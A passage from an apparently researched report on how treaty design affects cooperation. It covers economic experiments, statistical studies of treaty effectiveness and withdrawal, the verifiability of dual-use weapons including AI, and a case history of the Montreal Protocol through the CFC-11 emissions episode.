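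However, the groups chose which game to play, so the ones that switched may simply have been better at cooperating. Studies of real treaties have the same selection problem. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore made another 20 groups play both games before voting, with the tipping game in its costlier form. Fifteen groups coordinated successfully in the tipping game. The other five failed, and none of them chose it when they could vote. A tipping point makes full cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and a bad first experience can discourage people from choosing a design that might have worked later.

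Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel in MARPOL, the treaty against pollution from ships. For more than fifty years, governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged. These limits were cheap to meet in principle but hard to monitor. In the 1970s governments turned to a costlier rule that required tankers to keep their oil separate from their ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship met the standard and refuse entry if it did not, and nearly all tankers now comply.

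### Linking the shared good to trade

Trade restrictions are another way to create a tipping point. In an experiment for their 2019 work on coercive trade agreements, Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of five vote on whether to make free trade conditional on contributing. If a group voted for the condition, contributors put tariffs on non-contributors, who retaliated.

The experiment compared two ways of creating the link. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote was enough, and nobody had to contribute afterwards. Under the treaty rule, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it reached the tipping point, which was three of the five players when the gains from trade were high and four when they were low. Those who had voted for it then had to contribute for five rounds before they could withdraw. Each row of the table shows the results for 20 groups.

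| Gains from trade and rule | Groups linking after the first vote | Contributions in those groups | Groups linking after the last vote | Contributions in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, unilateral | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| High, treaty | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Low, unilateral | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Low, treaty | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

After the last vote, groups without the link contributed between 17 and 36 percent. Groups with the link contributed much more under either rule, although here too the groups had partly selected themselves. The treaty rule delayed linking but almost eliminated failed attempts. This mattered because groups rarely recovered from failure. In 15 of the 18 cases where coordination failed under the unilateral rule, the group either failed again or gave up on linking.

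Other groups needed a majority vote to create the link but did not have to contribute afterwards, and they did no better than groups under the unilateral rule. The advantage of the treaty rule therefore seems to come from the temporary ban on leaving, not from the vote. Part of that advantage is built into the design, because at least four of the five players had to contribute when trade gains were low. The software enforced their promise, but a government can break a treaty it has ratified, so the experiment shows how much a reliable commitment is worth without showing that states will keep one.

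### Costly sanctions and commitments that can only rise

Sanctions look less promising in *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024), which allowed their targets to retaliate. In the experiment, 315 students played in groups of three, each with one small, one medium and one large "nation". Imposing a sanction took 1 point from the sender and 8 from a small target, 5 from a medium one or 2 from a large one. Players could join a club whose members contributed only if at least one other player joined, and who had to sanction anyone who withheld contributions. The club raised cooperation compared with a plain shared fund but did not raise total earnings, presumably because the points lost to sanctions and retaliation offset the gains. A sanctions rule can thus improve compliance without leaving members better off, which may weaken their reasons for keeping it.

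Another way to strengthen a treaty is to let commitments rise but never fall. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, each new national pledge is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested a similar "ratchet" rule on 368 people in groups of four. In each of five rounds, players could contribute up to 100 units, and every unit returned half a unit to each group member. Under the ratchet rule, nobody could contribute less than in the round before. The experiment also varied whether players made one decision per round or five smaller ones.

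The ratchet did not increase cooperation, but splitting each round into five decisions did. Without the ratchet, splitting rounds raised average contributions from 31.5 units to 59.5, and it also helped groups that had the ratchet. Smaller, more frequent steps let people test one another at little risk. Gallier and colleagues explain that players who cannot cut back under the ratchet have no way to respond to free riders, so they protect themselves by starting low. In a simulation where half the players always free rode and the rest copied others, the ratchet made no difference to total contributions if it lowered the average opening contribution from 25 units to about 10.

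This suggests that a ban designed to tighten automatically may start with a weak limit, because states may resist a strict one if they expect never to be able to relax it. But the players could not leave the game, whereas most treaties allow withdrawal. A right to withdraw might make states more willing to accept a ratchet, but it would also make the ratchet easier to escape.

### From students to states

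The sums at stake in these games are small. In the ratchet experiment, people earned €13.10 on average for about an hour. Mokos (2024) found that participants in a climate game cooperated more when they had to earn their starting money. Competition between players made the outcome worse, but competing for money is very different from military rivalry. No player in the treaty games risks invasion by giving something up, so the results provide little evidence about the security fears that can pull states out of arms bans. The players could also see exactly what everyone else had contributed, whereas inspectors cannot see everything a state does in a secret weapons programme.

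Each player in these games also decides alone, without an industry or an electorate to satisfy. Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told Inside Climate News that the influence of fossil-fuel companies over politics is the "first order problem" in climate policy. If she is right, games about free riding leave out the main obstacle.

The ranking of treaty designs in the laboratory may carry over to real treaties even if the sizes of the effects do not. In their pledge-and-review paper, Barrett and Dannenberg accept that a laboratory experiment cannot predict what will happen under the Paris Agreement, but argue that it can compare having a review with having none. There is some evidence that rankings can hold in a different setting. Earlier laboratory work had found that negotiators cooperate more when they bargain over one common commitment, such as a minimum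 carbon price, than when each makes its own pledge. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, tested this in simulated negotiations run with Model United Nations associations, and the results supported it. However, participants in a simulation are not diplomats with instructions from their governments.

Rankings of treaty designs can also change within the laboratory. In the trade experiment, average earnings were higher under the treaty rule than under the unilateral rule when the gains from trade were low, but not significantly different when the gains were high. A ranking is most likely to carry over to real treaties if the factors missing from the game would affect both designs about equally. Results for peer review may not carry over, because anonymous grades are a poor substitute for criticism from allies, voters and the press.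 Results for trade penalties may not carry over to weapons bans, because the games leave out armed rivals.

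## Statistical studies of many treaties

Studies of real treaties include the armed rivals, industries and voters that the games leave out, but they lose the random assignment of rules.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier of the Global Strategy Lab, a research centre at York University in Toronto, and their colleagues published the first review to pool research on treaties of every kind. As Poirier described in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the team went through about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

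The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour, migration and trade. To put them on one scale, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A high Z means that an effect is clearly different from zero, but not necessarily large. For example, a treaty that seems to cut pollution by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, has a Z of 4, while one that seems to cut it by 30 percent, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, has a Z of 1.5.

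In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. As groups, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that violations will have few consequences. Closer monitoring after a country joins could also make its record look worse.

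The title of their summary overstates the evidence. They acknowledge that many of the treaties have failed or lacked rigorous study. Pooling results for a whole field can also hide one treaty that works among several that don't. The review measured whether treaties changed behaviour, which is weak evidence of whether they later gained members or stricter rules.

The team then compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, perhaps because a country that cheats its trading partners can lose access to their markets regardless of the treaty's terms. The enforcement result is less likely to be due to chance because the team had planned the comparison in a published protocol, *International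 law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. But in the protocol, enforcement included "naming and shaming" as well as fines and legal penalties, while the team later used a narrower definition that required a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority.

Treaties negotiated in small forums also did better than those negotiated among many countries. Poirier and Hoffman think large negotiations may weaken the text, since everyone has to agree to it. Poirier also told Nautilus that small groups may consist of countries that already wanted the same thing.

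Studies that measured change from signing found the largest effects. Hoffman writes that ratification had much smaller effects and entry into force had none. He and Poirier infer that negotiations may persuade governments to change. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed after deciding to change anyway. If a government starts complying when it signs, a study that compares the years before and after entry into force will miss the early progress, because it counts that progress as part of the "before" period.

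### How often states leave

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 denunciations of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year, according to Couveinhes Matsumoto's *La dénonciation des traités* (2022). A denunciation is a formal notice that a state is leaving a treaty. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found only 572 exits between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties, but it counted only cases in which one state left while others stayed bound. Helfer (2005) notes that a state automatically denounces certain treaties when it ratifies a newer one, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

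Schmidt's figures amount to one exit for every 130 ratifications. This low rate is weak evidence that treaties get states to do anything difficult, since states have little reason to leave a treaty that requires little of them. The count also excludes states that stay in a treaty without following its main rule.

Schmidt compared how often other states ratified agreements with a state before and after it left a treaty. In the seven years after an exit, the departing state's former treaty partners ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it than they otherwise would have. States outside the treaty also knew about the exit but did not reduce their ratifications in the same way. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages relations with the states left behind more than it damages a country's general reputation. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects,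 while exits from environmental and human rights treaties did not.

A loss of 7.9 percent is unlikely to deter a government that fears invasion. The figure may also overstate the loss for states that leave a treaty after others have. Schmidt studied only the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all, because one exit makes others more likely. States that leave at about the same time and for the same reason, as Poland and its neighbours did with the landmine treaty, have little cause to punish one another.

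Forbidding exit altogether has not stopped determined states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, though neither organisation had an exit clause. Helfer points out that all of them returned within a few years and accepted the organisations' description of their absence as a pause in participation.

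### Whether an easy exit buys a deeper commitment

Treaties differ greatly in how hard they are to leave. A country can quit the International Monetary Fund at any time (Huikuri 2023), but no party could leave the Paris Agreement in its first three years. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep applying it to existing investments for another 20 years.

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. Governments can agree to stricter rules if they know they can leave should the bargain turn out badly. Suppose a ban is worth 3 to a government if its region stays peaceful, which has a 70 percent chance. If a neighbour turns hostile, the ban costs the government 2 for each year it remains bound. With a notice period of n years, joining is worth

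0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2n = 2.1 − 0.6n

The government will join if the notice period is shorter than 3.5 years. Suppose a stricter ban would be worth 4 in peacetime but −4 a year under threat. Joining is then worth 2.8 − 1.2n, so the government needs an easier exit from the stricter ban, with at most about 2.3 years' notice.

The other members have the opposite worry, that a partner will leave suddenly and exploit their restraint. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) builds on an argument in Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) that long notice periods help against free riding because they give other members time to react. If the partners in the example need three years to rebuild their arsenals, they can agree with the government on the milder ban but not on the stricter one.

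There is little evidence that governments make this trade-off. Players in the ratchet experiment seemed to commit less because they could never lower their commitments, which fits the insurance argument, but in the trade game a temporary ban on leaving seemed to help. The two results are compatible if states will accept being locked in for a fixed period but not forever, which is the assumption behind the Paris Agreement's three-year rule.

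Comparing treaties doesn't settle whether exit clauses affect how many members leave, because drafters choose the clauses to suit the problem. If they write long notice periods where the temptation to leave is greatest, treaties with long notice periods may lose more members even though the delay discourages leaving. Bargaining power also affects the choice. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats an easy exit as a concession that established powers can offer a rising state to get its agreement. Easy exits would then be most common in treaties whose members expect to want different terms later.

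Random sampling helps with another problem, researchers' habit of studying famous treaties. Schmidt notes that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. A random sample fairly represents treaties in general, but more than 250,000 treaties exist, so 234 are unlikely to include many technology bans.

### Which dual-use technologies states can limit

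Coe and Vaynman theorize that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing a state's other weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies allow such inspections, and they measure two properties.

The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert civilian equipment into weapons. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the range of tasks the technology performs and the cost of each additional unit. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because inspectors will see many things that have nothing to do with the treaty.

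Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 weapons and weapon platforms from existing catalogues and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They used a written codebook to rate each technology high or low on both properties. When a technology's rating changed, they split its history into separate episodes, which gave 29 episodes in total.

| Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Episodes | What happened |
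|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early space weapons |
| No | No | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Limits on many weapons, with restricted inspections or none |
| No | Yes | 5 | No agreements on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or later space weapons; a biological weapons treaty with serious verification problems |

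Conditions for arms control are best when a technology has a clear military use and few other uses. When its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart but it has few uses, states can accept close inspection. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that inspectors checking nuclear plants would steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any danger to the country's other defences. When a weapon is easy to recognise but widely used, states limit what inspectors can see. The Korean War armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the last combination in the table, technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used.

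Their strongest evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the same two rivals were negotiating. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space launches used the same boosters and sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviets rejected. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos and using larger, visibly different rockets for space. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

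Space weapons became harder to restrict after the 1960s. In 1967 American officials were confident that they could spot a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons without inspections. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial jobs, and spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also changed in those years, but bad relations alone cannot explain the first failure, because the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the satellite talks were making no progress.

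Other parts of the coding are more doubtful. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory, even though it is an agreement in the dead zone, because they argue that its verification problems made it flawed. They treat the failure to limit early rockets as consistent with their prediction of "modest" prospects, but would presumably have said the same of a success. Only two episodes test the most favourable combination. The study also does more to explain whether states can reach an agreement than what happens to it afterwards, though the space case implies that a technology can become impossible to restrict further over time.

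Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone, and suggest regulating what states do with it instead of what they possess. Their 24 technologies do not include computer chips, because a chip is a component and not a weapon. In their appendix, they give semiconductors and high-performance computers the two ratings that define the dead zone. They left such technologies out partly because states had seen little to gain from limiting them, so it would have been unfair to count the absence of treaties as a success for the theory.

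### A catalogue of attempts to control weapons

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states did. Their verdicts fall into these groups:

| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
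| Successful, or largely so | 24 | Blinding lasers; weapons in Antarctica |
| Mixed or partial | 5 | Incendiary weapons; missile exports |
| Short-lived | 3 | Warship limits between the world wars |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | Missile defences; intermediate-range missiles |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows; bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Fire-tipped weapons in ancient India |

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the results to how much states want a restriction and how practical it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, meaning the suffering, instability or social upheaval it causes. Military value usually counts for more, which is why governments have given up poison gas but not nuclear weapons. A restriction is practical if it is clear what is banned, states can comply in wartime, they can check on one another, and few countries need to agree. Fear that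 an enemy will respond in kind matters more than the law. Syria's government, for example, used gas on people who could not retaliate.

The catalogue offers some evidence that simple rules work better. Three of its agreements let states keep a weapon but regulate its use. Those on submarines and landmines failed, and the one on incendiary weapons had mixed results. The 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines outright did much better than the 1980 rules on their use. But the Cold War had ended in between, and the 1997 treaty attracted mostly countries willing to give up mines, so simplicity may not fully explain the difference.

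States can use new technology to get around a rule that is too specific. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but not gas released from canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early bans describe a weapon's purpose. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers lasers intended to blind people permanently, whatever their design. Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because there is no clear line to draw, but that states might restrict particular uses. This view is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe's.

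A success rate of 24 in 44 would be a misleading forecast for a new ban. In three of the successes, states held back without any written agreement. Such tacit restraint is easy to find when it holds, but a tacit understanding that never formed leaves no record to count as a failure. Four more successes are bans on placing weapons in Antarctica, in orbit, on the moon and on the seabed, where states had few or no weapons to remove. Whether a ban counts as a success also depends on the date of the assessment. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth rated the landmine ban "generally successful, with some exceptions" and warned that Russia's neighbours might reconsider it, and several have since done so.

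### Strong rules and easy problems

The same difficulty affects the search for good treaty designs. Suppose governments write 20 treaties on easy problems and 20 on hard ones, and 80 percent of the easy treaties and 20 percent of the hard ones succeed, whatever their rules. If 15 of the easy treaties and 5 of the hard ones have enforcement clauses, 65 percent of the treaties with clauses will succeed, compared with 35 percent of the others, so enforcement will look very effective although it has no effect. If governments instead put the clauses in 15 of the hard treaties and 5 of the easy ones, the percentages swap and enforcement will look harmful.

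Both kinds of selection probably occur. Hoffman and Poirier's result on enforcement may partly reflect governments accepting penalties where they expected to comply. The opposite pattern may explain a surprising result in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis on how long arms control agreements last. Budlong found that a lack of verification was one of the conditions associated with lasting agreements, and suggested that there may be an ideal level of verification. But the treaties with the most verification often cover the weapons that states care about most. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had very intrusive inspections and required the superpowers to destroy missiles they had already deployed. The 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed has no inspection system of that kind, and it has outlived the missile treaty because hardly anyone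 wanted to put weapons there.

Statistical corrections need many comparable cases, and there are few true bans. Only four of the 44 entries in Scharre and Lamberth's catalogue are treaties that outlaw developing, making, stockpiling and using a weapon: those on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth rate all four "generally successful, with some exceptions", so the catalogue contains no failed ban of this type whose design a researcher could compare with theirs.

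## Case history: the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals for cooling refrigerators, making foam and propelling aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and eye damage.

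In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to share research and gave them a way to add stricter agreements later, but set no limits on any chemical. They had discussed limits, but the United States and the European Community each favoured a rule that it already met. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans and wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories were not fully using.

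Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

### From a freeze to zero

The original protocol, reproduced in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set modest limits. Developed countries had to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. They only had to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. But the last CFC cut was hard to cancel, because it would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

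The table shows how the parties tightened these limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* describes most of the steps up to 2007. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are CFC substitutes that do less damage to ozone, and HFCs are later substitutes that contain no chlorine.

| Meeting | Limits for developed countries | Limits for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
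| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs: half the 1986 level by 1998. Halons: freeze | The same steps ten years later |
| London, 1990 | CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride: zero by 2000. Methyl chloroform: zero by 2005 | Zero by 2010; methyl chloroform by 2015 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons: zero by 1994. CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform: zero by 1996. HCFCs: cap, then cuts from 2004, reaching 99.5 percent in 2020. Methyl bromide: cap | No change to the 2010 and 2015 deadlines |
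| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide: zero by 2005 | Zero by 2015 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane: zero by 2002 | Zero by 2002 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs: the cut due in 2010 raised from 65 to 75 percent | Zero by 2030 instead of 2040, apart from small amounts mainly for servicing old equipment |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs: 15 percent of the starting level by 2036 | 20 percent by 2045 or 15 percent by 2047 |

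Under the 1987 text, a developed country that used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could have kept using 50 tonnes a year forever. Within five years the parties had agreed to lower that limit to zero starting in 1996, two years before the original 50% cut was due.

### How the parties change the limits

Article 2 provides for adjustments, which bind every party six months after formal notice, and amendments, which need ratification. The parties used both in London. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the adjustments date from 29 June 1990 and took effect on 7 March 1991. The amendment from the same meeting did not enter into force until August 1992.

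The parties must seek consensus on an adjustment before they can vote on it. In 1987 the vote required two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of world consumption, which gave the biggest users most of the power. The current consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), also requires separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so neither group can impose a stricter limit on the other, though no single government can block one. An outvoted government cannot file an objection or a reservation and can only leave the whole treaty, on a year's notice.

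Article 6 requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel has included engineers from companies that used the chemicals. When a firm told its government that no substitute existed, negotiators could ask people who had tried the alternatives. Electronics firms, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards with water instead of a CFC solvent, or skip the cleaning. The panels' advice also gave governments a regular occasion to tighten the rules without calling new treaty talks.

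### Trade, time and money

The treaty could not enter into force until at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Early members therefore knew that it would cover most of the market once it took effect.

Article 4 then gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed outside. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. The article also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits, so the restrictions targeted free riding rather than non-membership itself.

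The article also addresses a weakness of amendments, which is that parties can decline to accept them. If a party has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical, the others must treat it as a non-party when trading that chemical. A state that skips an amendment can therefore lose access to the market for the chemicals the amendment covers, even though it remains a member of the treaty.

Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators, so trade restrictions alone did not satisfy them. Article 5 let a developing country delay each of the original limits by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. In the 1987 text, the parties promised only to "facilitate" financial aid. China and India did not join until after the London meeting, where the parties created the Multilateral Fund.

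Under Article 10, the Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. A refrigerator maker can claim the extra cost of converting its production line, for example, but not the cost of an expansion it would have made anyway. Developed countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments. This limits the free riding among donors that Barrett warned about, because the scale fixes each country's share and donors negotiate only the total.

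The treaty also gives donors a reason to pay. A developing country can give notice that it cannot comply because aid has been inadequate, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem. Payment and compliance therefore depend on each other, which is unusual among the bans compared here.

The ten-year delay allowed factories in developing countries to keep making CFCs legally after developed countries had stopped, and smugglers moved some of these CFCs to buyers in rich countries. In 1997 the parties responded with Article 4B, which requires every party to license imports and exports of controlled substances.

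### Exemptions and missed deadlines

The limits have several exceptions. After a phase-out date, the parties can allow continued production for uses they agree are essential, as they did for CFCs in asthma inhalers until other propellants were ready. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, has a looser exemption for "critical" uses, which a government can qualify for by showing that losing the gas would cause significant market disruption. American strawberry growers lobbied hard for this exemption and kept using methyl bromide for more than a decade after the 2005 deadline. The rules also exempt methyl bromide for treating goods in quarantine or before shipment.

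A less visible exception is that the treaty's definition of production leaves out any chemical that a factory uses up entirely in making another one. Carbon tetrachloride and HCFC-22 are both used this way in large quantities. Companies can therefore keep making chemicals that the treaty has otherwise phased out, and some of what they make escapes into the air.

Article 8 required the parties to decide at their first meeting how to handle violations. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) includes the resulting procedure and a list of possible measures. A committee of ten parties examines each case. A government can report its own difficulties. The response can range from technical help to a warning or the suspension of treaty rights, including trade rights.

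Russia was the hardest early test of the protocol's non-compliance procedure. In 1995 it announced that it could not stop making CFCs by 1996. The other parties restricted its exports and arranged funding to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Russia was nearly five years late, but it neither left the treaty nor rejected the rule. It is unclear whether money or pressure mattered more, because the parties used both at once.

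### How DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. In the mid-1970s it disputed Molina and Rowland's theory but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It looked for substitutes, then largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives would have cost customers more.

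In 1986 DuPont and an American industry group announced support for international limits on the growth of CFCs, but they still opposed deep cuts. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic reduction. Eleven days later, a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

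Historians disagree about why DuPont came to support controls on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), stressed commercial advantage. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, and a ban would create a market for more expensive replacements that DuPont was well placed to develop. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), put more weight on the expert assessments and rejected the idea that DuPont had a substitute ready. Other accounts emphasise the fear of lawsuits, or of an American law that would bind DuPont but not its European competitors.

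The timing counts against the simplest profit explanation. DuPont backed limits in 1986, but factories making the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators did not open until the early 1990s. DuPont's commercial position also probably changed little between 4 and 24 March 1988, but the scientific evidence did change. Profit may still explain why that evidence was enough to persuade the company. A company that earned most of its revenue from CFCs and had no substitutes to sell might have challenged the panel's report for years.

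Once DuPont and its competitors had built factories for the replacements, they had more reason to support an early end to CFCs. But producers and equipment makers argued for a slow phase-out of HCFCs, which were among the replacements, so that they could recover their investment. The Copenhagen meeting gave developed countries until 2020 to cut HCFC use by 99.5 percent and until 2030 to end it. In 2007 the parties made the cut due in 2010 somewhat deeper and, in a bigger change, made the deadline for developing countries ten years earlier.

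### Extending the treaty to HFCs

HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming. Some of them warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) notes that HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, mainly because HFCs were replacing the chemicals the treaty had banned.

Bringing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the treaty was controversial because they do not destroy ozone and the separate United Nations climate treaty already covered their emissions. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger et al., 2026) dates the first proposals to 2008. Supporters found a legal basis in the Vienna Convention, which covers changes to the climate that affect the ozone layer. They also argued that controlling a few producers was easier than measuring leaks from millions of air conditioners. Two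 American companies, Honeywell and Chemours (formerly part of DuPont), had developed replacements and supported the Kigali Amendment.

Developed countries began their cuts in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, and a smaller group, including India and several hot countries in the Persian Gulf, has until 2028. In October 2026 the Ozone Secretariat reported that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had joined the amendment, and by mid-November allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) put the number at 176. The United States, China and India have joined. The 22 parties still outside include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

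The ban on trading HFCs with outsiders does not begin until 2033, so most governments joined well before they could lose any trade. They may have been anticipating the ban, or they may have wanted money from the Fund. Many may also have thought the amendment would require little sacrifice.

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and almost all parties met their first targets. This fall after years of rapid growth suggests the limits are starting to take effect. But part of it may be artificial, because the limits for most developing countries depend on how much they used from 2020 to 2022, which gave their companies a reason to buy more in those years.

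### The return of CFC-11

Under Article 7, parties report their own production and trade, and the treaty has no international inspectors. Scientists provide the main independent check by sampling the air at stations around the world.

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and one-fiftieth breaks down each year, a loss of 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by 30,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 70,000 tonnes. This estimate depends on how long the gas lasts. If one forty-fifth breaks down each year, the loss is about 111,000 tonnes, and emissions must have been about 81,000. Scientists then have to subtract leaks from the bank, which is the gas still held in old foam and refrigerators, before they can say that anyone is making more.

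In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the level of CFC-11, once a common foam-blowing agent, was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) jointly estimated how long CFCs last in the atmosphere and how much remains in old equipment and foam. They put unexpected CFC-11 emissions at about 23,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, partly because they found that the gas probably breaks down faster than scientists had assumed.

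Measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan helped locate the source of the extra CFC-11. Winds from eastern China brought bursts of the gas, which researchers traced back using weather models. In 2019 a team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol attributed a rise in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to the region, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was roughly 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

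The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China had dropped sharply. The violation lasted for years but ended soon after scientists exposed it, without trade sanctions or a Chinese threat to leave the treaty.

This was partly luck, because the two stations belonged to research networks and happened to be downwind of the factories. Nobody has located the rest of the increase with the same confidence. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another banned chemical, have been more persistent. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year, over a decade after the treaty ended the chemical's use as a solvent. Because factories are still allowed to use it to make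 other chemicals, these emissions are weaker evidence of illegal production than the CFC-11 emissions were.

### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23 is a harder case. Most of it is a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is used as a refrigerant and as an ingredient for plastics such as Teflon. HCFC-22 production has grown by about a quarter since 2015, because the phase-out does not cover its use as an ingredient. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its parties to destroy the by-product "to the extent practicable".

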